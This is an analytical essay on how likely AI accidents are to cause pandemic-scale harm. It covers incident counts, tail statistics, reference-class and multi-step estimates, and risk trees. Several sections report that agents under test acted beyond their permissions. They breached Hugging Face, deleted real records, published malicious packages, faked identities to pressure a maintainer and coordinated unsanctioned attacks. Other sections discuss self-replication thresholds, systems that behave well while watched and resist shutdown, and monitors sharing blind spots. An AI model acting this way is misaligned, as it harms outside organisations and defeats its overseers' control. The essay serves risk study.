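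One of the most expensive failures of a system that does learn from data was at the property company Zillow, which in 2021 wrote off about $300 million on homes it had bought with the help of a price-forecasting algorithm. The losses claimed from general-purpose AI are smaller. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because Google's AI search feature had allegedly made up statements that cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents.

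A software failure that didn't involve AI did far more financial damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Trout and colleagues estimate the U.S. losses at tens of billions of dollars, compared with about $20 trillion for COVID-19.

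| Event | Deaths | Money lost | Orders of magnitude below COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot cases (alleged) | 1 each | – | 7 (deaths) |
| Wolf River Electric (alleged) | 0 | Tens of millions of dollars | About 6 (money) |
| Zillow | 0 | About $300 million | 5 (money) |
| Boeing 737 MAX (fixed rules) | 346 | About $20 billion | 5 (deaths), 3 (money) |
| CrowdStrike outage (no AI) | None confirmed | Tens of billions of dollars in the US | About 3 (money) |
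| COVID-19 | 22.1 million | About $20 trillion in the US | – |

The CrowdStrike outage is a useful benchmark because it shows how far an accident can spread when many organizations depend on the same product. AI has a similar weakness because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A defect in one model could cause failures at thousands of firms on the same day. But the outage also shows that a widespread accident need not be deadly. The update crashed computers on every inhabited continent within hours, and most of the harm was lost time.

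### Break-ins during tests

The most alarming accidents of 2026 did little measurable harm. According to OpenAI, its models breached Hugging Face in July while it was testing their hacking ability, and they also broke into its own research systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit oversight of OpenAI.

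The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI has called the episode a potential "warning shot" for loss of control.

Anthropic then searched its own records of about 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into outside organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A fourth case, from January, was in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

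All four cases happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it about an hour later. The model then got into a security company's database. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

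The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident from 25 to 28 July. It ran hacking tests 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

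These were accidents, because the testers meant the models to attack only practice targets. The known damage is stolen credentials, exposed or deleted data, and the cost of cleaning up. The institute's case was a *near miss*, which Wei and Heim define as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases did some harm, but they too matter mainly for what might have followed.

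People were slow to notice these incidents, which is one reason to worry. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. The institute's monitoring raised an alarm on the fourth day of the unsanctioned activity, although staff began reviewing it within minutes.

The models' behavior is a second reason. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its mind in September, after editing the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real and rerunning the model from that point. The model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This matters for tail risk because a reckless model will be reckless wherever people use it, while a company can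 fix a bad network configuration in a day.

There are also reasons to interpret these cases cautiously. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't remove, and Cyber Daily reported that the institute asked people to interpret its case "with caution and nuance". Anthropic found that its newer live monitoring would have blocked the behavior in its own cases. Its models also worked alone, kept to the task and didn't try to hide what they had done. The fact that they kept to the task is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that the damage stayed small because the task was small, and that a model with a larger goal could do far more harm.

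The number of known cases is growing quickly. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most had no known real-world consequences, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Since companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, even a low failure rate produces many incidents. A British monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The project relies on users' posts on X, so publicity about Hugging Face may explain part of the increase. The project's title also uses "loss of control" broadly, for any system that escapes its user's control, even briefly.

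No one can yet convert these counts into a rate of disasters, because that requires knowing what fraction of near misses turn into serious accidents. Aviation has decades of records of both, but AI has had no disaster from which to estimate that fraction.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

The total number of AI incidents is rising, but AI use is rising much faster. Trout and colleagues wanted a rate of AI failures per unit of use, like road deaths per mile driven. No public source fully counts either AI failures or AI use, so they built an index of each from several partial measures.

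The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's reports of harmful content, similar reports and account bans from Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Their ratio was 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

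The fall doesn't depend on any single series. Leaving out one series at a time gives a final ratio between 0.11 and 0.31. Leaving out two at a time still gives a clear decline in 35 of 36 combinations, and the exception is largely due to missing data for 2023.

It is less clear what the index measures. It includes banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, which are evidence of misuse, often misuse that a company stopped, so it isn't an accident rate. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if nothing had become safer. The only comparison that uses a single company's data shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%.

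The rate seems to be falling, but Trout and colleagues believe the worst single loss is growing. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which cost the airline less than a thousand dollars. For 2025 they cite the Wolf River lawsuit, and they expect some of the wrongful death cases now in court to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

Part of such a rise would happen even if the tail weren't getting heavier, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents. If losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, as heavy as the tail of hazard B in the first section, 3.77 times as many incidents would raise the typical maximum about 14-fold. The jump from Air Canada to Wolf River is more than 10,000-fold. But these are chosen examples, one of them is still an allegation, and Zillow had already lost $300 million in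 2021. The tail is plausibly getting heavier, since companies now let AI agents control more valuable things, but a handful of cases can't establish that.

### How little an empty tail proves

No AI accident has come near the scale of COVID-19 since general-purpose chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the rate of such disasters when none has been observed. If they strike at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ*T* = 2.996, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*T* a year.

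For four years the bound is 0.75 events a year, or one COVID-scale AI accident every 16 months. Nobody thinks the true rate is that high. The bound shows only that the quiet years are not what rules it out. Lower rates are harder still to tell apart:

| True rate of COVID-scale AI accidents | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.75 a year | 5% |
| 0.1 a year | 67% |
| 0.02 a year | 92% |
| 0.001 a year | 99.6% |

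A rate of 0.02 a year is within the range for pandemics as deadly as COVID-19. If AI accidents that deadly were just as frequent, four years would most likely pass without one. The upper bound would fall to 0.02 only after 150 years without a disaster.

The figure of 0.75 assumes a constant rate. If the danger has instead grown as fast as the usage index, about 4.5-fold a year, most of the exposure falls in the latest year, and the upper bound on the current rate rises to about 2.3 events a year. If only models from the past year could cause such a disaster, the earlier years provide no evidence and the bound is 3 events a year.

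Smaller accidents could help estimate the risk of larger ones if there were enough of them at different sizes. Marani and colleagues could estimate the tail for epidemics because their record ran from minor outbreaks to the 1918 influenza. For general-purpose AI, the database has many accidents that killed nobody and a few that may have killed one person. A curve fitted to those death counts can't show how quickly the probability of an accident falls as the death toll rises from one to a million.

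## How could an AI accident kill as many people as a pandemic?

A pandemic grows large because each case causes more cases. If every patient infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. A disease can therefore kill many people without being especially deadly. COVID-19 did so because billions of people caught it, although only a small fraction of them died from it.

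Ordinary accidents don't multiply the way a pandemic does. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed an average of 173 people, and it would take about 5,800 such crashes to kill a million. For an AI accident to kill millions, one failure would have to spread to a huge number of places or set off something that can already kill millions, such as a nuclear arsenal.

### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

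In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the worst risks facing humanity over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research organization, to carry it out. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out that AI, unlike the other five, has no physical effect of its own. They think it makes other dangers worse. It can do this through misuse, by helping an attacker, or through accidents, by influencing an important system in ways nobody wanted. They describe five pathways to catastrophe.

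| Pathway | Example | The study's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A faulty AI warning convinces a leader that an attack has begun (accident) | Much likelier than an AI system setting off a weapon itself |
| Pandemic | AI helps someone design a pathogen (misuse) | Knowledge isn't enough, because someone still has to make the pathogen |
| Environmental damage | AI maximizes crop yields and gives forests no value (accident) | About as likely as people causing such a catastrophe themselves |
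| Breakdown of critical systems | Financial AI fails faster than people can correct it (accident) | Depends on how weak and connected the systems already are |
| Human disempowerment | A very capable system takes power in pursuit of its own goals (accident) | "No compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years |

The nuclear pathway has the fewest steps. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, so a single false warning could cause more deaths than any pandemic on record, even if the AI failure didn't spread. Human judgment limits this pathway, since a leader would have to believe the warning and choose to retaliate. But *automation complacency*, the tendency to trust a computer's output instead of checking it, weakens that safeguard. Willis and colleagues cite research in which psychologists found this tendency in aviation, medicine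 and military work.

In the study, AI leads to a pandemic through misuse, but an accident could follow a similar route. If an AI system that had escaped human control got someone to make a pathogen, the pathogen would then spread on its own.

Overall, Willis and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that AI would turn any of these dangers into a global catastrophe within 30 years. They also found little rigorous modeling and little evidence of any kind about how likely AI catastrophes are, so their conclusion is closer to "unknown" than to "unlikely".

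### One fault in every copy

Copies of an AI model share the same hidden defects. If they all encounter something that triggers one of these defects, such as an unfamiliar kind of input, they could all fail in the same way at once. Human doctors, by contrast, make different mistakes, so one doctor's error rarely harms another's patients.

Shared faults already occur on a small scale. Willis and colleagues cite a study in which facial-analysis programs trained mostly on images of lighter-skinned people misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. AI systems can also share reckless behavior. For example, the same Claude model acted harmfully in most of Anthropic's reruns of its hacking exercise.

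The death toll from this kind of failure is limited in a way that an epidemic's isn't, because one faulty copy of a model doesn't make another faulty. The toll is the number of people exposed times the chance that the fault kills each of them. If 500 million people relied on one model for medical advice, bad advice would have to kill one in 500 of them to cause a million deaths. A million deaths in a single week would be impossible to miss. Spread over four years, they would amount to one user in 2,000 each year, which would raise the users' death rate by roughly 7% if they otherwise died at the world's average rate. National statistics might show the increase but not its cause.

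The number of deaths therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone finds the fault and stops it. Willis and colleagues are pessimistic about repairs. Errors may appear only after release, engineers may not understand what causes them, and a quick software patch may not work because changing a model's behavior usually means retraining it. Retraining can also hide a fault instead of removing it. But people can stop using a faulty model without repairing it, by going back to an older version or to human staff, as long as they have kept either.

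### Failures that spread from one system to another

A cascade is more like an epidemic, because one failure does cause others. An AI system managing a power grid might misjudge demand and overload part of it. As lines shut down, neighboring lines carry more power and shut down too, and then water pumps, payment systems and hospitals lose electricity. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events *normal accidents*. As Chin explains, small failures in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another can combine into a disaster, even if each part seems to work as intended.

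The best-known software cascades are in finance. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one large sale and then to one another's sales, and almost $1 trillion of US share value disappeared. Prices recovered within half an hour. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in its new software. Neither case involved a general-purpose AI model, and neither is known to have killed anyone.

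A cascade would have to last a long time to kill millions. People die when they go without clean water, heating, food or medical care for long enough, and a market crash that reverses in minutes doesn't cut off any of these. The CrowdStrike outage spread around the world in hours but didn't cut them off for long enough either, since the computers could be repaired. A cascade that destroyed equipment would be worse, because large electrical transformers can take a year or more to replace.

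Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in a later RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that as AI becomes part of essential services, failures of advanced models could disrupt those services widely. This is a reason to expect more or larger cascading failures. It is weaker evidence for millions of deaths, which would require services to break down in many countries at once, for longer than emergency supplies and repair crews could cope.

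### Systems that copy themselves

An AI system that could set up more copies of itself would have an epidemic's multiplier. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, worked out when such a population would grow. In the simplest version of their model, each agent tries to add more agents, for example by breaking into a computer and installing a copy there. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile, a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears in the time one attempt takes, because people shut them down or their stolen passwords expire. The population changes by

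*N*(κ*q* − μ)

per round, where *N* is its current size. An agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so over its lifetime it adds κ*q*/μ new agents. This ratio corresponds to the average number of people each patient infects, so the population grows only if it is above 1. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives essentially the same condition: agents can persist once they make copies faster than people take them down.

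Agents that work together may behave differently, because they can share what they discover. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success then rises with the size of the group. If a group of 16 succeeds with probability *p*₁₆, a group of *N* succeeds with probability

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁₆) × (*N*/16)^(−β),

where β measures how much collaboration helps. In their example, β is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. It therefore shrinks. The break-even size is

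16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents.

A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out and might conclude that the model was safe, although 500 of the same agents would multiply. Ecologists call this dependence on population size the *Allee effect*, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it to 86 agents, and reducing β to 0.02 raises it to about 5,800. OpenAI has run around 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on hacking-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. So nobody can say whether real populations are near a threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that they are. Their model also assumes that computers never run short and that a large population loses the same share of its agents as a small one.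 If defenders notice large groups more easily, losses could rise fast enough to prevent any takeoff.

Surviving outside the developer's own computers has so far been the hardest step. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on the separate skills that replication requires. The models could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. Identity checks were still an obstacle in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites the institute's finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

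The July attack on Hugging Face matters partly because agents with stolen credentials may not need to pass identity checks. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Crawley and Tanaka count this as recruitment, one of the ways a population of agents can grow, although OpenAI was already running the recruited agents.

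Even successful replication would not be deadly in itself. A virus makes people ill as it copies itself inside their bodies. A million copies of an AI system on hijacked servers would mostly cost the servers' owners money, unless the copies also damaged something that people need to stay alive.

### Systems that resist correction

Unlike a virus, a misaligned AI system might plan around the people trying to stop it. If it can tell that its developers would change its goal, it might behave well while they are watching and gain money, computers or authority. It might then use these in ways that people can't reverse. It might kill people by attacking them to avoid a shutdown, or by taking resources they depend on. It would not have to hate anyone to do this, because staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, an argument known as *instrumental convergence*.

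The evidence that AI systems have the necessary abilities is suggestive but poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and self-preservation. It rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability estimate. Deception had the broadest support. The only two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to understand and use facts about their own circumstances, which a model would need to behave well only while watched.

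No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues note that this may be hard to fix, because responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Their review covers only models available by mid-2025. A year later, the Hugging Face attack provided evidence from outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorized. The attack shows that agents can work together for days against their developer's wishes, but not that they would resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

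The last step, from control of computers to mass death, has the least evidence. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually leave out the physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. The example pathway he maps, in which a superintelligent system makes bioweapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction.

RAND researchers have described the danger differently over time. In 2024, Willis and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years. A year later, Somani and colleagues called loss of control "increasingly plausible", citing signs of deception, self-preservation and replication. The two views are compatible, since people could lose control of a system that never becomes able to take over the world.

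### Thresholds and heavy tails

Crawley and Tanaka's agents die out on one side of a threshold and multiply on the other. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, asks how a threshold would affect the distribution of harm. In his model, a single quantity α fluctuates at random. It might be a system's computing resources or its degree of independence, and Perrier leaves this open. As long as α is below a critical value α_c, the system is safe and the harm *Y* is zero. Above α_c, the system jumps to a different state, and a bigger jump does more harm. The central relation is

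Pr(*Y* > *y*) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(*y*)).

The chance of harm greater than *y* equals the chance that α passes the threshold by at least η(*y*). If this held for a real system, engineers could use the day-to-day variation in α to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

Perrier's worked example is a *fold*, a standard shape in the mathematics of sudden change, in which the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If harm is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance, so its tail has the same shape as the tail of α. Suppose α follows a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. Then α crosses the threshold about 2.3% of the time but exceeds it by two standard deviations only 0.003% of the time, so extreme harm is very rare. If α has a heavy tail, so does the harm. The tail is even heavier if harm rises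 more steeply with the jump. For example, if harm is the fourth power of the jump, its tail exponent is half that of α.

The general theorem instead assumes that η(*y*) shrinks toward zero as *y* grows. Taken literally, this means that almost every crossing causes practically unlimited harm, which conflicts with the fold, where η(*y*) grows. A bell-shaped distribution of α can produce a power law under another form that Perrier mentions, in which the jump is largest just past the threshold and smaller further out. Extreme harm then occurs only when α falls in a narrow band between α_c and α_c + η(*y*), so the central relation has to change. But it is hard to think of an AI accident that would do the most damage when a system had barely crossed the threshold.

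Perrier doesn't fit the model to data or identify a measurable quantity that behaves like α. His fold example suggests that a threshold can make harm sudden without making the distribution of harm heavy-tailed.

### Would something stop it first?

Skeptics doubt that software could overcome the physical obstacles to killing people on this scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues looked for a way AI could kill everyone on Earth, and he reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be extremely difficult. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would survive, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. The system would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical equipment, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep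 working after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

Causing extinction is far harder than killing as many people as a pandemic, though. COVID-19 killed about 0.28% of humanity, and a nuclear war with many survivors could kill far more. An AI system that caused such a war wouldn't need to aim for extinction or survive the collapse of society. Vermeer also accepts that people might unintentionally build a system with all four abilities, and any deaths it caused on its own would count as an AI accident. Physical obstacles still rule out most routes to a million deaths. The main remaining routes are nuclear weapons, pathogens, a long loss of essential services, and a fault that harms a very large number of users without being noticed.

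Another reason for doubt is that people would try to contain the damage. COVID-19 would have killed far more people without control measures, and people can switch off a data center, unlike a virus. But a response starts only when someone notices the problem, and Anthropic took seven months to discover its January break-in. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Models that anyone can download are harder to contain, because no single company can monitor or switch off every copy.

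The most hopeful argument is that smaller accidents will come first and prompt people to protect themselves. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that after the attack the company brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, and let independent investigators study its models' behavior. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the institute's own accident and the actions that followed. METR urged AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Opinions had begun to shift earlier. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the recent evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", though his main example was a new model's hacking ability, which is as much a misuse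 risk as an accident risk.

All of this happened after accidents that are not known to have killed anyone, so protection doesn't always have to wait for a disaster. It is less certain that there will be enough warnings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". If Crawley and Tanaka are right about thresholds, small groups of agents would fail harmlessly until a larger group took off, and the failures would look like evidence of safety. Pandemics are also a discouraging precedent, since most countries were still unprepared in 2020 despite the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

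The nuclear pathway may give the least useful warnings. When a leader dismisses a false alarm from an AI system, nobody is hurt and the public may never hear about it. The first accident that everyone notices could therefore be one in which a leader believes a false alarm, and it could also be the largest.

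## How are losses estimated for AI accidents that have never happened?

No AI accident has been as large as a pandemic, so analysts have to estimate the probability of one without past cases. Some use the rates of other kinds of events. Others multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, or write scenarios for insurers to price. AI companies base their arguments on tests of their own models. The resulting estimates vary widely. Even among those based on the rates of other events, the probability of human extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

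### Rates borrowed from other events

A *reference class* is a set of past events that resemble the one an analyst wants to forecast. The analyst starts with how often these events ended in disaster, and may then raise or lower that estimate based on other evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this method usually works better than reasoning from the details of the case at hand, although it feels less natural.

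In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the method to AI systems more capable than any human. His figures don't separate accidents from misuse, but most of the concern behind them is about systems that nobody controls. These are his main results for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | What counts as a disaster | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
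| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | A failure that kills everyone | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Extinction of another species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

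The highest class average is about 1,200 times the lowest. Estimates within a class also depend heavily on the type of average used. For the arrival of a more intelligent species, a class based mostly on humans' effect on other animals, the ordinary average is 6.7% and the geometric average is 0.5%. Freitas-Groff got mean estimates between about 0.03% and 4% for human extinction by 2070, depending on how he combined the classes. He also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, with means of 16% to 26%.

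The figures for inventions show how little data can lie behind such an estimate. Freitas-Groff started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to express near-total ignorance about a probability. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the updated estimate for the next one is

0.5/(*n* + 1).

His results imply that he counted about 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.5/82, or 0.61%. When he grouped them into about seven categories, the estimate rose to 6.3%. Starting from a uniform distribution would be equally ordinary, but it would change the formula to 1/(*n* + 2) for *n* inventions and double the first estimate to 1.2%. The only firm evidence in these calculations is that humanity still exists, and nobody could have recorded its extinction.

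Critics call this sort of argument *reference-class tennis*, because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection has some force but doesn't defeat the argument, since some classes are more plausible than others, and it is useful to know which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his collection, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other species, the more worried they should be about AI. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and says nobody should treat it as definitive.

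For disasters short of extinction, analysts can borrow a tail exponent from an industry that has had enough accidents to estimate one. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated one for nuclear power from the costs of 175 incidents and accidents. They found an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 for the period after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in each data breach.

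If losses from AI accidents followed one of these power laws, the exponent would give the chance that an accident above some starting size turns out to be far larger:

| Source of the exponent | Tail exponent | Chance of being at least 1,000 times the starting size | Chance of being at least a million times the starting size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents (cost) | 0.55 | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| Epidemics (deaths) | 0.62 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
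| Data breaches (records lost) | 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| An invented, lighter tail | 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.0000001% |

With the nuclear exponent, about 1 in 45 AI accidents that cost at least $1 billion would cost at least $1 trillion. The share would be 1 in 126 with the exponent for data breaches and 1 in 32,000 with the lighter tail. The three real classes give fairly similar results because all three are known for heavy tails. Plane crashes would be just as natural a comparison, but a crash can't kill many more people than the planes were carrying. The deadliest, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583.

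The right reference class may depend on the type of accident. A faulty AI system in a single aircraft can do about as much harm as a plane crash, while a failure that spreads through a power grid may have no such limit. The classes also measure losses in different units, and dollars, deaths and stolen records need not have the same tail. Many data breaches are deliberate attacks, which would count as misuse if the attacker used AI. An exponent gives only the shape of the tail, so an analyst who wants a yearly probability also has to know how often accidents of at least the size where the tail begins occur. The nuclear industry has just over one event a year that costs more than $20 million, but nobody has a comparable count for AI.

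Nuclear accidents suggest that ordinary safety improvements don't necessarily reduce the risk of extreme losses. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail in the same period. Trout and colleagues suspect the same pattern in AI.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known estimate specific to AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways their makers never intended and permanently take it from humanity, so his estimate covers accidents but not misuse. He split this outcome into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

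| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
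| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The headline result is about 5%. The fourth row gives a 13.5% chance of AI accidents that do more than $1 trillion of damage. That is closer to the scale of a pandemic, though $1 trillion is less than a tenth of the output that the IMF expected COVID-19 to cost. Neither figure is a probability of mass death, because people could lose a trillion dollars, or even control of the future, without dying.

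Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Progress in AI since then bears mainly on the first two steps. If both are treated as certain, the remaining four multiply to about 10% even with his original numbers. The total therefore depends mostly on the later steps, and people who accept the same structure can assign them very different probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the argument, put the total above 77%.

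Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of several steps biases the estimate downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and these small underestimates compound. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 26%. People also forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. For example, if misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people's defenses have probably turned out weaker than expected, which should raise the probability of the next step.

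Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and noted that a 50% chance of clearing each would give Trump about a 2% chance of clearing them all. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so one bad forecast proves little, but the hurdles were clearly related. A candidate strong enough to clear the first three had a better than even chance of clearing the fourth.

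A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's product covers one route, so the probability of catastrophes that skip one of his steps would have to be added. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a detailed, coherent story tends to feel more likely than it is, and breaking it into steps makes people notice how much has to go wrong. I can't see a general rule for which bias is larger.

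 Comparing the product with a direct guess at the whole question at least exposes a large gap between the two.

Nuclear engineers use a more developed version of the same idea, called *probabilistic risk assessment*. They start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe, and draw a tree of what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. They estimate each safeguard's failure rate from tests and from the failure rates of its parts, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in disaster. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI in which assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society.

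Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid issues a dangerous command twice a year. An automatic check misses one such command in 10, a human operator misses one in 10 of those that get through, and the grid's physical protection fails one time in 100. The rate of serious accidents is then

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year,

or one every 5,000 years. Now suppose the operator relies on a summary written by the same AI model that performs the automatic check. When the check misses a dangerous command, the summary often misses it too, and the operator lets half of them through. The rate rises to 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years, although no individual part has become less reliable. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It is a serious problem for AI because companies often use one model to monitor another that shares its training and its blind spots.

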